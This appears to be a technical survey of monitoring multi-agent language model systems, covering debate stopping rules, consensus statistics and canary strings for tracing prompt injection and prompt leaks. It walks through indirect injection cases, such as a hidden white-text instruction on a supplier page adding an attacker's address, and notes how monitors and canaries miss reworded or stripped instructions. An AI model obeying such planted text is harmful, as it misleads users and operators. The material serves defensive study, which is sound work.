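# Detecting Prompt-Injection Propagation and Stalled Deliberation in Multi-Agent Language Model Systems

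## How agents debate, how pipelines pass messages, and what a monitor sees

A multi-agent language model system is software in which several language models work on one task and read one another's output. Each model is an agent with a role, a prompt, and often tools or a memory. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), ordinary generative AI produces text or images for people to use, while an agent connects to other software and can plan and act without a person stepping in.

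Agents share work in two main ways. In a debate, they answer the same question, see one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. In a pipeline, each agent does a different part of the job and passes messages, files or memory records to the next agent.

A debate can end in agreement that no argument supports, or continue without settling anything. In a pipeline, an instruction that an outsider planted in one document can spread from agent to agent until it reaches one with the power to carry it out. The finished answer or email may look normal in all of these cases, so to detect these failures an operator has to watch the process, such as how many rounds a debate took, which agents changed their answers, and where a marked piece of text appeared.

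For example, a company might want a daily note on a supplier's prices. A reader agent fetches the supplier's web page and writes a summary to a memory that all the agents share. Three debaters read the summary and choose one of three options: send it, send it with a warning, or hold it for a person to check. A sender agent carries out the choice and emails the result to the purchasing manager. The reader and sender resemble the agents in a test system that Wang (2026) built to study attacks in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, where one agent fetches a page and writes a summary to memory, and a second reads the memory and sends a report. Wang's system has no debate.

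### The standard debate procedure

The usual debate procedure comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Each agent first answers the question without seeing the others' answers. It then receives the other agents' answers and reasoning, along with a prompt to update its own answer. This step repeats for a set number of rounds, and the majority answer in the last round becomes the group's answer.

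*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) writes the revision step as a formula in which an agent's answer in round t depends on the question, its own answer from round t−1 and the other agents' answers from round t−1. All agents therefore revise at once, in response to positions that the others may be changing in the same round. If one agent argues for "hold" and another for "send", each may persuade the other, and they will still disagree after swapping answers. When the answers are too long to fit into a model's input, Wynn and colleagues have another model call summarise them first, which adds another point at which text can change between agents.

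Papers number debate rounds differently, so comparing their round counts requires knowing whether each paper starts at 0 or 1. Wynn and colleagues number the blind round 0 and then run two rounds of revision. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) numbers the blind round 1, so a debate with the same two revisions would have three rounds. Du and colleagues also label the blind answers Round 1 in their worked examples.

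The stopping rule matters at least as much. *ARLArena* (2026) describes a debate that ends when more than half of the agents agree or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. Tillmann (2025) found such a cap in almost all the systems reviewed in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*. Most of them decide by majority vote, by a separate judge model, or by consensus, which Tillmann defines as no agent disagreeing. If two of the three debaters in the price example first answer "send" and the third answers "hold", a majority rule ends the debate after the blind round. A consensus rule continues it until all three agree or it reaches the cap.

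It is still unclear whether debate improves accuracy. Du and colleagues tested three agents running the 2023 version of ChatGPT on arithmetic problems. A single agent solved 67.0% of them, a majority vote among agents 69.0%, and a debate 81.8%. Wynn and colleagues tested ten groups drawn from three small models, comparing each debate with a majority vote on the answers agents gave before seeing one another's. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, every group did worse after debating, by between 0.8 and 8.0 percentage points. On grade-school mathematics, most groups improved.

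Du and colleagues found that their agents nearly always converged on an answer, although convergence is not guaranteed in principle. They described the agents as "agreeable", perhaps as a result of training on human feedback. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. In one example, a puzzle about numbers on the faces of a cube, three agents first answer A, C and D, then all give the correct answer, D, after one revision. A record of the letters alone would look the same if D had been wrong and two agents had simply given way.

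In the price example, one debater might notice that a figure in the summary cannot be right and answer "hold" while the other two answer "send". If the first debater switches to "send" in the next round without anyone having dealt with the figure, the result is empty agreement. That change of answer is a flip, and because no new evidence or argument justified it, it is also a capitulation. Deliberation would be stalled if the three debaters each defended a different option, or traded options back and forth, until the cap stopped them.

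### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads so that the model will treat it as an instruction. In the direct form, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines it, the attacker is the system's own user, who types instructions meant to override the developer's. In the indirect form, the attacker is a third party who controls something the model will read, such as a web page or a document, and the user is often the victim. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it against Bing's chat assistant. They also anticipated prompts that spread like computer worms and models that write an injection into a memory shared with other applications.

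Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data as a single stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Nothing in the model enforces a boundary between the two, whereas a database can keep commands and stored data strictly apart. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's model that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. David C concludes that developers may never fully remove the weakness.

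In the price example, the attacker needs to control only the supplier's page. There the attacker hides an instruction, in white type on a white background, to add a certain address to every report. The reader agent may leave the instruction out of its summary or copy it in. If the instruction is in the shared memory, all three debaters read it before their blind round. Their answers are then independent of one another but all depend on the poisoned record, so a unanimous "send" is no evidence that the record is clean. The sender agent may then follow the instruction or ignore it.

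A filter on incoming web pages can catch an injection only where it enters the system, not as it spreads between agents. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) attacked a six-agent pipeline for analysing financial documents, using 50 injected texts for each of 14 routes, and reported the highest success rate among three models from 2024. Direct injection succeeded in 19% of attempts, and injection through tool outputs, such as retrieved documents, succeeded in 43%. Injection through messages between agents, which never pass through an input filter, succeeded in 31%. On one route, an injected instruction kept the coordinating agent from ending a compromised workflow in 24% of attempts, which suggests that a process that will not finish can be a symptom of an attack.

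Newer models differ widely. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) studies instructions that one session stores in memory and a later session acts on. In the last session, the agent was asked to send an ordinary status email to the team. GPT-5.4 included the attacker's address in 20 of 20 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 5 of 20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6 of 20. When GPT-5.6 Sol and Haiku included the attacker, they also sent the email to the team, so a check on whether the task had succeeded would have passed.

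### What a monitor can record

Most monitoring starts from a trace, a timed record of the steps in a run. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes shared logging conventions in which every agent invocation, model call and tool call becomes one entry. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) lists typical fields: the agent's identifier, the step number, the tool name, and a short preview or hash (a fixed-length fingerprint) of the input. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) adds memory operations and hand-offs between agents to the recorded steps, and puts a typical run at tens to a few hundred entries.

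A program can count rounds, compare answers, note flips, list tool calls and search for exact strings without understanding the language. To make use of the string search, an operator can plant a canary string, a unique marker whose later appearance or absence shows what happened to the text around it. Wang's logger checks every tool call for such a marker, the word SECRET followed by eight characters. Other checks require a person or machine that can understand the text.

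| Event in the price example | What counting and matching show | What takes reading |
|---|---|---|
| A debater moves from "hold" to "send" | A flip, its round, and the majority it joined | Whether a new argument justified the move |
| The debate reaches its cap | The round count and the sequence of answers | Whether the arguments were getting anywhere |
| A canary from the web page appears in memory | The match, the time and the agent that wrote it | Whether the record repeats the instruction or warns against it |
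| The reader agent rewords the planted instruction and drops the canary | No match | That the instruction survived |
| The sender agent emails an unfamiliar address | The tool call and the recipient | Whether the user wanted it |

The case in the row about warnings does occur. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, 17 of the 40 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and Haiku left a plain forwarding order in memory, and 11 of those leaked the email. The other 23 runs stored a warning, a request for verification, or nothing that named the address, and none leaked. A search for the attacker's address would not distinguish a warning that names it from an order to use it.

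Even simple signals depend on how the debate and its logs are designed. Flips are easy to count when debaters pick from fixed options but hard to count in free text. A log that keeps only hashes for privacy can be used to check whether two texts are identical, but not to search for a canary inside a longer text. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* describes a system in which each agent writes its own log, so an engineer has to join the logs to follow one request. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls, and watching for failed calls in particular, because attackers usually need several tries.

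### How to measure a detector

Recall is the share of bad cases that a detector flags. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of good cases that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of its alarms that are right. Precision depends on how common bad cases are, which is a fact about the traffic and has nothing to do with the detector. If p is the share of bad cases, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, then

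precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

Suppose that 1 message in 1,000 carries an injection, and that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of clean messages. Out of 100,000 messages, 100 are injected and the detector catches 90. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 8% of its 1,089 alarms are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag fewer than 0.1% of clean messages.

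Published detectors may be less accurate than the one in the illustration. Paul and Nandy report a false positive rate of 2.3% for the classifier that checks messages between their agents. With the same assumed recall and rarity of attacks, about 4% of its alarms would be correct. Their example workflow has 15 messages between agents, so if the classifier checked each message once and its errors were independent, about 30% of clean tasks would set off at least one alarm. Test sets hide this problem because they contain so many attacks. About two-thirds of Wang's text-based runs were attacked, and at that rate more than 99% of the illustrated detector's alarms would be correct. False alarms may also be less of a problem in monitoring debates, if stalls are common. If 1 debate in 10 stalled, a detector with the same recall and false positive rate as the illustrated one would be correct in about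 91% of its alarms.

Many detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which it raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false alarm rate. AUROC (or AUC) summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It doesn't account for how rare bad cases are, and it can make a detector look better than it is in other ways too. Wang trained a classifier on 21 features of agent runs to predict harmful actions and got an AUROC of 0.853 when the test runs came from the same attack scenarios as the training runs. On scenarios absent from the training data, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.57. Part of the first score came from identifying which model was running, because some models were easier to attack.

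Researchers and engineers have drawn four lessons about how to monitor these systems. The first is to count rounds, since every debate already produces this number and a statistical stopping test, such as the one in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), can use it. The second is to plant canaries, because an exact match is easy to check and leaves little doubt about whether a piece of text got through. The third is to read the messages and map which agent influences which, because recognizing capitulation or a reworded instruction requires understanding what the messages mean. The fourth is to design the pipeline so that less depends on detection, for instance by giving the sender agent a fixed list of addresses.

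## The case for counting rounds

Round statistics require only the round number and each agent's answer. This record takes up almost no storage and needs no second model, and the operator can keep it even where privacy rules forbid keeping the messages. A planted instruction may change the agents' answers, but it cannot make a counter skip a round, whereas a model that reads the messages to check them might follow the instruction. Because the data are plain numbers, the operator can also use statistical methods developed for clinical trials and factory quality control, and calculate their error rates in advance.

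### What to count

*Rounds to agreement* is the number of the round in which a debate first meets its agreement rule. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing the rule (majority or unanimity) and whether the count includes the blind round. A debate that reaches the round cap without agreement has no such figure. Its agents might have agreed one round later or never, so an average that counts the cap as the round of agreement is too low.

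The *cap rate*, the share of debates that reach the cap, depends on the cap itself. In simulations for *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Andrea Morandi of Cisco found that the cap rate was under 1% with a cap of eight rounds, about 3% with six, and about 8% with four. Cap rates from two systems are comparable only if both use the same cap.

*Flips per round* is the number of agents whose answer differs from the one they gave a round earlier. *Unanimity per round*, as Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, define it, is the share of questions on which all agents give the same answer in that round. Here is a possible debate from the price example, where "warn" means to send the note with a warning:

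| Round | Debater 1 | Debater 2 | Debater 3 | Flips | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind round | hold | send | send | none possible | no |
| First revision | hold | warn | send | 1 | no |
| Second revision | send | send | send | 2 | yes |

A majority rule would have stopped this debate before any of the three flips. Flips can also show changes that vote totals don't, such as two agents swapping answers. *HCP-MAD* (2026) describes a stopping rule for this case in a two-agent debate. A counter goes up each time the agents swap answers and returns to zero when the pattern breaks.

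Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Should we be going MAD?*, already recorded how often agents changed their answers, how varied the first answers were, and whether the agents agreed by the last round. They also recorded the round in which an agent first gave the right answer, but this requires an answer key, so it can't be used on live traffic. In one experiment they told an agent to agree with the others a set percentage of the time, which changed how much the agents agreed in the first round. The normal level of any of these statistics therefore depends on the prompt, and an operator who rewrites the prompt has to measure it again.

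A pilot by Xu and colleagues gives some evidence of how quickly agents normally agree. It used 50 graduate-level science questions and ten pairings of weaker and stronger models. Unanimity rose steeply over the first few rounds, and both unanimity and accuracy had largely levelled off by round four. In a system like theirs, a debate that is still split after four rounds will probably stay split. However, their agents speak in turn, so only the first speaker answers without seeing another agent's answer. A unanimous first round is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the agents had answered separately.

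### A sequential test

An operator who watches a debate round by round has to decide when the evidence of agreement is strong enough to stop. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a general method for such decisions, the sequential probability ratio test. The test adds up the evidence after each observation and stops once the total favours one of two hypotheses strongly enough. Morandi applies this test to debates.

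The observation after each round is a consensus score s, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement), which a judge model assigns after reading the agents' latest positions. The two hypotheses are that the agents have converged and that they have not. Before using the test, the operator collects debates of both kinds and fits a curve to the scores of each. The curve f₁(s) shows how likely each score is in a converged debate, and f₀(s) shows the same for an unconverged one. Morandi uses Beta curves, a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1. Two parameters, a and b, set the shape of each curve, and its mean is a/(a + b).

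Each score then contributes a log-likelihood ratio, ln[f₁(s)/f₀(s)]. This is positive if the score is more typical of convergence and negative if it is more typical of disagreement. The test adds up the contributions of all R rounds so far:

Λ = ln[f₁(s₁)/f₀(s₁)] + … + ln[f₁(s_R)/f₀(s_R)].

The debate stops with a verdict of "consensus" if Λ reaches an upper threshold A, and with "no consensus" if it falls to a lower threshold B. Otherwise the agents go another round, until the cap ends the debate without a verdict. The thresholds come from the error rates that the operator is willing to accept. If α is the chance of declaring consensus where there is none, and β the chance of missing a real one, then

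A = ln((1 − β)/α) and B = ln(β/(1 − α)).

With both error rates at 5%, A is ln 19, or 2.94, and B is −2.94. The test therefore stops when the scores are 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other.

Morandi's worked example uses Beta(3.5, 6) for unconverged debates, with a mean of 0.37, and Beta(6, 3) for converged ones, with a mean of 0.67. For this pair the contribution of a score simplifies to

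2.5 ln s − 3 ln(1 − s) − 0.577.

| Score | Contribution | If this is the first score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −3.93 | stop: no consensus |
| 0.35 | −1.91 | continue |
| 0.52 | about 0 | continue |
| 0.60 | +0.89 | continue |
| 0.70 | +2.14 | continue |
| 0.78 | +3.34 | stop: consensus |
| 0.85 | +4.71 | stop: consensus |

A first score of 0.85 is about 111 times more likely in a converged debate than in one that has not converged, so one round is enough. A debate that scores 0.60 and then 0.70 needs two rounds, because neither score is enough alone but their log-likelihood ratios add up to 3.04. The paper gives a ratio of 3.50 for a score of 0.78, but the formula gives 3.34. The paper also puts the crossover, the score that is equally likely under both hypotheses, near 0.55, while the formula gives 0.52. Neither error changes a decision in the example.

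The test needs fewer rounds when the two curves are further apart. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average contribution of one round when a given hypothesis is true. It is 1.99 for converged debates and, with the sign reversed, 1.84 for unconverged ones. From these values, Wald's approximation predicts that the test will need 1.33 and 1.44 rounds on average. In Morandi's simulations of 50,000 debates of each kind, it needed 2.34 and 2.41, because the total usually jumps well past a threshold instead of landing on it. This overshoot also lowered the simulated error rates to 1.5% and 1.7%, below the permitted 5%.

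These simulations are weaker evidence than they look, because Morandi searched for curves that would produce a planned average number of rounds. They show how the test behaves if real scores follow such curves.

### Results with real models

GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro debated 200 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, and 200 from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Claude Opus 4.6 was also the judge. Morandi compared the sequential test, capped at eight rounds, with a debate of five fixed rounds and with a simple majority vote on the agents' separate answers.

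| Benchmark | Procedure | Accuracy | Average rounds | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Vote | 99.0% | 1 | 3 |
| GSM8K | Five rounds | 99.0% | 5 | 15 |
| GSM8K | Sequential test | 97.0% | 1.01 | 4.06 |
| MMLU | Vote | 94.4% | 1 | 3 |
| MMLU | Five rounds | 93.8% | 5 | 15 |
| MMLU | Sequential test | 94.2% | 7.99 | 31.96 |

On GSM8K the test ended 98% of debates after one round and used 3.7 times fewer calls than the five-round debate. Four calls are just enough for three first answers and one judgement, so the count here includes the blind round, and in nearly every case the agents never saw one another's answers. What the test did, in effect, was to take a vote and check that the voters agreed. The plain vote did as well with one call fewer. The two-point loss in accuracy could be chance, as could every other difference between procedures on the same benchmark. (The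 paper also reports that 0.5% of the GSM8K debates reached the cap. That cannot be right, because a single eight-round debate among 200 would raise the average to at least 1.035 rounds.)

On MMLU, 99.5% of the debates reached the cap, and the test used about twice as many calls as five fixed rounds. The judge's scores averaged well above 0.9, which means that the agents mostly agreed from the start and were not deadlocked. The debates ran to the cap because of what Morandi had calibrated the test to detect.

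In the simulations, the two curves represented converged and unconverged debates. In the real test, Morandi fitted one curve to debates that ended with the right answer and the other to debates that ended with a wrong one, using 40 separate questions per benchmark. This distinction is more useful if the judge's score reflects it. On GSM8K it seemed to, with mean scores of 0.85 for right answers and 0.38 for wrong ones. On MMLU the means were 0.93 and 0.95 respectively. Agents looked just as united when they settled on a wrong option as when they settled on the right one, so the score was almost useless for telling the two apart.

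Based on the published MMLU curves, a perfect consensus score of 1.00 contributes only about 0.07, so eight of them add up to less than 0.6, against a threshold of 2.94. The most negative contribution any score can make is about −0.30, so eight rounds cannot reach the lower threshold either. The test could stop before the cap only if the judge reported persistent disagreement, with scores averaging around 0.55 or less, and it would then have classified the agents as having converged on a right answer.

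A high cap rate can therefore mean that the measuring instrument has failed, even when the debate is fine. In the simulations, the share of debates that reached the cap rose as the divergence between the curves fell, from none at 3.80 to 0.4% at 1.99 and 14.2% at 0.70. On MMLU, where the measured divergence was close to zero, nearly all debates reached the cap. Exposing this failure is one of the better arguments for the method. A fixed five-round debate would have returned the same answers on MMLU without any sign that its agreement was uninformative. The sequential test made the problem obvious, and the calibration step had already exposed it after 40 questions.

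The calibration rests on very few wrong debates, though. If the agents were as accurate on the 40 calibration questions as on the others, only two or three MMLU debates ended in a wrong answer, and perhaps one or none on GSM8K. A curve for wrong debates based on so few cases could look quite different with another sample. Morandi recommends 50 to 100 debates for real use, but at 94% accuracy even 100 would contain only about six wrong ones. An operator needs enough wrong debates to calibrate on, and collecting those takes longer than reaching a total of 50 or 100.

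This test also does not fully avoid reading content. Wald's arithmetic uses only numbers, but the judge that supplies them reads the agents' positions, and Morandi did not test the judge against agents that try to fool it. Where the debaters choose from fixed options, as in the price example, an operator could replace the judge's score with the share of agents who chose the leading option. That would remove the weakness, although with three agents the score could take only three values.

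### When rounds are not independent

The stated error rates assume that each round's score is independent of the others, given whether the debate has converged. In real debates the scores are correlated, because the agents have read the previous round and a judge that was too generous once will probably be too generous again for the same reason. When that happens, the test counts the same evidence several times.

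Morandi simulated scores with increasing correlation between neighbouring rounds, while keeping the permitted error rates at 5%:

| Correlation | False consensus | Missed consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 0.2 | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.41 | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| 0.6 | 6.5% | 7.2% |

The errors grow more than fourfold, but because they start low, they exceed the permitted rate only at the highest correlation. The average debate lengthens from 2.38 rounds to 2.69. Morandi thinks real debates have correlations between 0.2 and 0.5, in which case the stated error rates would roughly hold. The paper does not measure the correlation in its real debates, so an operator would have to measure it before relying on those rates.

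The test also assumes that a debate is either converged or unconverged throughout, although the purpose of debating is to move the agents from disagreement to consensus. Suppose that the agents in the worked example begin far apart, with a score of 0.35, and then come together, with a score of 0.85. The contributions are −1.91 and +4.71, and the total of 2.80 falls just short of the threshold because of the early disagreement. With a first score of 0.20, the test would return "no consensus" at once, and if that score came from the blind round, the debate would end before the agents had exchanged any arguments. An operator can avoid this by ignoring the lower threshold until the agents have revised at least once, but must then recalculate the error rates.

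### Stopping when the answers settle

Other methods detect when further rounds stop changing anything. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model debate questions such as which of two responses is better. After each round, their method counts how many of the seven are correct on each question in a batch. It then fits a curve that can have two peaks to those counts, because after two rounds of revision the seven were usually either all correct or all wrong.

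The method compares each round's curve with the previous one through the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F_t(x) − F_(t−1)(x)|,

where F_t(x) is the share of the fitted distribution at or below x in round t. If one round's curve puts 40% of the distribution below some value, the next puts 43% there, and the gap is smaller everywhere else, then D is 0.03. The debate stops once D has stayed below 0.05 for two rounds running. The second round guards against a false calm: in one test with Gemini 2.0 Flash the distance dropped below the threshold by round 3, rose again, and settled only from round 6.

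Across six benchmarks, the adaptive method stopped after two to eight rounds, and its accuracy was at most 1.03 percentage points below that of a ten-round debate. The threshold moderately affects when the debate stops. On one benchmark, the debate stopped after four rounds with a threshold of 0.20 and after six with 0.05, but ran to the ten-round cap with 0.01. Compared with a fixed three-round debate, the adaptive method with Gemini 2.0 Flash scored at most 0.6 points higher, well within the margin of error, and used four to eight rounds.

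The method counts right answers across a batch of questions, so it needs an answer key and stops the whole batch at once. An operator can use it to estimate how many rounds a type of question usually needs, but not to decide when to end a particular debate in progress. A live version could track the votes for each option, which would need no key, but Hu and colleagues did not test one. *SMADE-IE* (2026), a system for extracting information from text, comes closer to live use. It stops a debate when one candidate answer is clearly ahead, or when the estimated probabilities barely change from one round to the next.

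It is doubtful that adaptive stopping beats a sensible fixed limit. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) compared the two in debates where each agent hears from randomly chosen peers. The short fixed limit had the best average accuracy and used the fewest tokens. Accuracy was already close to its peak in rounds 2 to 5. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trains a model to decide both when to stop and which answer to accept. With a small Llama model as debater, this method reached 83.8% on GSM8K, but only 79.4% when the trained model chose the stopping point and a majority vote chose the answer. The case for round statistics is therefore stronger for monitoring than for saving money. If every debate runs to a fixed limit, rounds to agreement can't be used as a signal, but flips and unanimity still can.

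Agents can settle on a wrong answer, and a stopping rule based only on agreement cannot detect the error. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a statistical guarantee. Each agent gives a probability for every option, and the method averages them. It uses past questions with known answers to set a cut-off that the right option's average usually exceeds. For a new question, it keeps every option whose average is above the cut-off. If only one remains, the system acts, and otherwise it asks a person. With a cut-off of 0.15, averages of 0.70 for "send", 0.20 for "warn" and 0.10 for "hold" would leave two options, so the note would go to a person even if all three debaters had put "send" first.

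The operator chooses an error rate, say 5%, and the right answer is then among the remaining options at least 95% of the time, if new questions resemble the old ones. This rate is an average over all questions, so accuracy may be below 95% when only one option remains. In tests with three models, 586 debates on an exam benchmark ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer, and the method left more than one option, or none, in 81.9% of them. Simple cut-offs on the top probability caught about as many, but without the guarantee. The guarantee holds only for a round fixed in advance. A system that stops at the first round with a single option left has several chances to stop on a wrong answer, and Wang and colleagues give no guarantee for that case.

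### A control chart for capped debates

The statistics so far describe single debates or test batches. An operator can also track them from day to day with a control chart, which factories use to detect when a machine has drifted. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

Suppose that the company in the price example follows 200 suppliers and holds one debate about each every day. Past records show that 5% of debates normally reach the cap. On an ordinary day about 10 will do so, and if the debates are independent, the standard deviation is

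√(200 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 3.08.

Control charts conventionally raise an alarm beyond three standard deviations from the average, which here means more than 19.2 or fewer than 0.8 capped debates in a day. Chance alone would produce 20 or more about once in 375 days, or roughly one false alarm a year from the upper limit. If the true cap rate doubled to 10%, the chart would raise an alarm on slightly more than half of all days, and within three days about 90% of the time. If the rate tripled, the chart would almost certainly raise an alarm on the first day.

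The lower limit also matters. A day with no capped debates would happen by chance about once in 28,500 days. It might mean that a new model concedes more easily, or that a poisoned record has pushed every debater towards the same answer.

Pooling 200 debates gives the chart a manageable false alarm rate but hides individual cases. An attacker who poisons one supplier's page changes at most one debate in 200, and the chart will not show that change. The calculation assumes that the debates are independent, but a model update or a market shock can affect all 200 at once. If the daily counts have varied more than the formula predicts, the company should base its limits on the variation it has seen.

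Morandi suggests a simpler rule of recalibrating when the share of debates that reach consensus drifts by more than five percentage points. With batches of 200 debates and a normal share of 77%, chance alone would trigger that rule in about one batch in eleven, so a company that checked one batch a day would have a false alarm every week or two.

When the chart raises an alarm, the operator can look at unanimity per round before reading any messages. If unanimity has fallen as capped debates have increased, the agents are disagreeing more, perhaps because the questions have become harder. If the agents are as unanimous as before but the debates still run to the cap, the more likely cause is the judge or the code that extracts the answers.

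## The case for canary strings

A canary string can be used to track a single text, unlike a chart of daily round counts. Searching for it needs no second model, gives the same result every time, and leaves evidence that anyone with the logs can check. The search doesn't interpret the messages it scans, so no instruction in them can make it ignore a match.

### Three checks that use a marked string

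A match means different things depending on where the operator put the string. Operators put a *leak canary* in private text, such as an agent's system prompt, which holds its developer's standing instructions. The string should not appear in any output, so if it does, the agent has probably revealed some of the private text.

A *known-answer canary* is a string that the operator tells a test model to repeat. The operator places a suspicious document after this instruction. If the model's answer omits the string, something in the document has probably diverted the model to another task.

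A *tracking canary* is a string for use in tests. A tester puts it in a harmless imitation of an attack and runs that through the pipeline. The places where the string turns up show how far the text travelled.

| | Leak canary | Known-answer canary | Tracking canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the price example | The sender agent's private instructions | A test prompt run on the supplier's page before the reader agent sees it | An imitation attack on a test copy of the page |
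| Alarm | The string appears in an email | The string is missing from the test model's answer | The string appears in memory or in an email |
| What the alarm shows | Private text got out | The test model did not do its task | Text from the page got that far |
| What silence leaves open | The instructions may have leaked without the string | The working agent may obey text that the test model ignored | The instruction may have gone on without the string, or no agent opened the page |

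Real attackers do not put the operator's canary in their text, so a tracking canary measures a weakness before anyone exploits it. An operator can also mark real documents as they come in. If the mark later appears in an agent's output, the agent has copied part of the document, which may be harmless. A canary does not prove who wrote a message, which requires a cryptographic signature.

Tracking can also work across company boundaries. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for a firm dealing with a harmful agent of unknown origin. An authority acting for the firm puts a string that looks like a reference code into a message the agent will read. If the agent runs on a hosted model, the string reaches the hosting company, whose logs link each call to an account. That company finds the account by searching a narrow time window for the string. The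 protocol can use several canaries at once and accept a match when enough of them appear, so losing one does not end the search. Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection when the agent's owner is not trying to hide. An owner can remove exact strings by rewriting incoming text before it reaches the model, so against such owners the protocol relies on the meaning of the text instead.

### Why chance matches are negligible

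Wang's canaries end in eight hexadecimal characters, which allow 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion, possible values. If a log held a million random eight-character hexadecimal strings, the chance that any of them matched a given canary's ending would be about 1 in 4,300. Wang's search also requires a fixed word before the eight characters, which makes an accidental match even less likely.

Two canaries could also coincide with each other. Wang's study has 950 runs, and if each has its own canary, the chance that any two are the same is roughly

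(950 × 949 / 2) / 16⁸ = 0.0001,

or 1 in 9,500. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of canaries, so a company with a million in use at once should expect more than 100 coincidences among eight-character strings. With 16 characters, the chance of even one falls to about 1 in 37 million.

These figures assume that a proper random number generator picks the characters. People and language models asked to make up a random string favour some strings over others.

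### The leak checks in Rebuff and Vigil

Rebuff and Vigil, two open-source tools for detecting prompt injection, include a leak canary. By default, each puts a random string at the start of the system prompt and searches the model's answers for it. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested both on a document assistant that ran on GPT-3.5. They collected 11,000 prompts that had succeeded in extracting the assistant's instructions, 1,000 for each of 11 combinations of techniques. They also ran 1,000 ordinary requests. Since every attack prompt had worked, a good canary check should have raised an alarm for nearly all of them.

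| Check | Position of the canary | Leaks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Vigil, default | Start of the system prompt | 0% |
| Vigil, moved | Between the second and third sentences | 0% |
| Rebuff, default | Start of the system prompt | 0–1%, depending on the technique |
| Rebuff, with an explanation | In an added line at the end, which says when to output it | 41–94%, depending on the technique |

The assistant gave away its instructions but left out the canary. Gakh and Bahsi suggest that the model did not treat a random string at the top as part of its instructions. Moving the string into the middle did not help Vigil, and helped Rebuff on only a few prompts. After trying prompts by hand, they concluded that the model treated the punctuation around Vigil's canary as code comment marks and skipped the text between them. This is plausible, but they did not test different punctuation with everything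 else held constant.

The successful version of Rebuff added a sentence telling the model that the canary string was a secret, to be included only if someone asked for its instructions. Averaged over the 11 equal groups, this version detected about 72% of the leaks. Because it also moved the canary to the end of the prompt, the result does not show how much the position contributed.

Explaining the canary to the model also changes what a hit proves. An unexplained canary appears in the output only if the model copies the text around it. With the explanation, the model may output the string because it recognises a request for its instructions, whether or not it then reveals them. That may be enough for an operator who only wants to know about attempts, but an operator who has to decide whether a secret is still safe needs to read the model's answer.

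The canary check detected 41% of the plainest requests, its lowest rate, and 94% of attacks using one of the combined techniques, its highest. A trial with only elaborate attacks would therefore have overstated its effectiveness.

The tests also provide little evidence about newer models. Only about 2% of the same attack prompts worked on GPT-4o, and 19% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gakh and Bahsi did not report how often those models repeated the canary when they leaked. An operator can test this on any model with little effort by deliberately extracting the prompt and checking whether the alarm goes off.

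An alternative is to search each answer for passages from the private instructions. This can detect a leak even if the model omits the canary string, but it takes more computing than searching for one short marker. Both methods fail if the model reveals the instructions in an altered form.

Leak checks can also run while the model is still writing. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) describes a canary check for systems that answer questions from a collection of documents, which an attacker may try to extract. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a canary usually takes up several. The program searches each new block of tokens together with the previous one, so that it can find a canary that begins in one block and ends in the next. The blocks are at least as long as the longest canary, so with canaries of up to 12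 tokens and blocks of 12, no canary can stretch over more than two blocks.

A leak canary can have high precision even if it misses some leaks. Suppose that 1 answer in 1,000 leaks the instructions, that the check catches 72% of the leaks, and that 1 clean answer in 10,000 contains the canary for some harmless reason, such as an error message that quotes the prompt. About 88% of the alarms would then be correct. When bad cases were equally rare, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of clean messages had only 8% of its alarms correct. The 1-in-10,000 rate is invented, and an operator would have to measure the real one on ordinary traffic.

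### Known-answer detection

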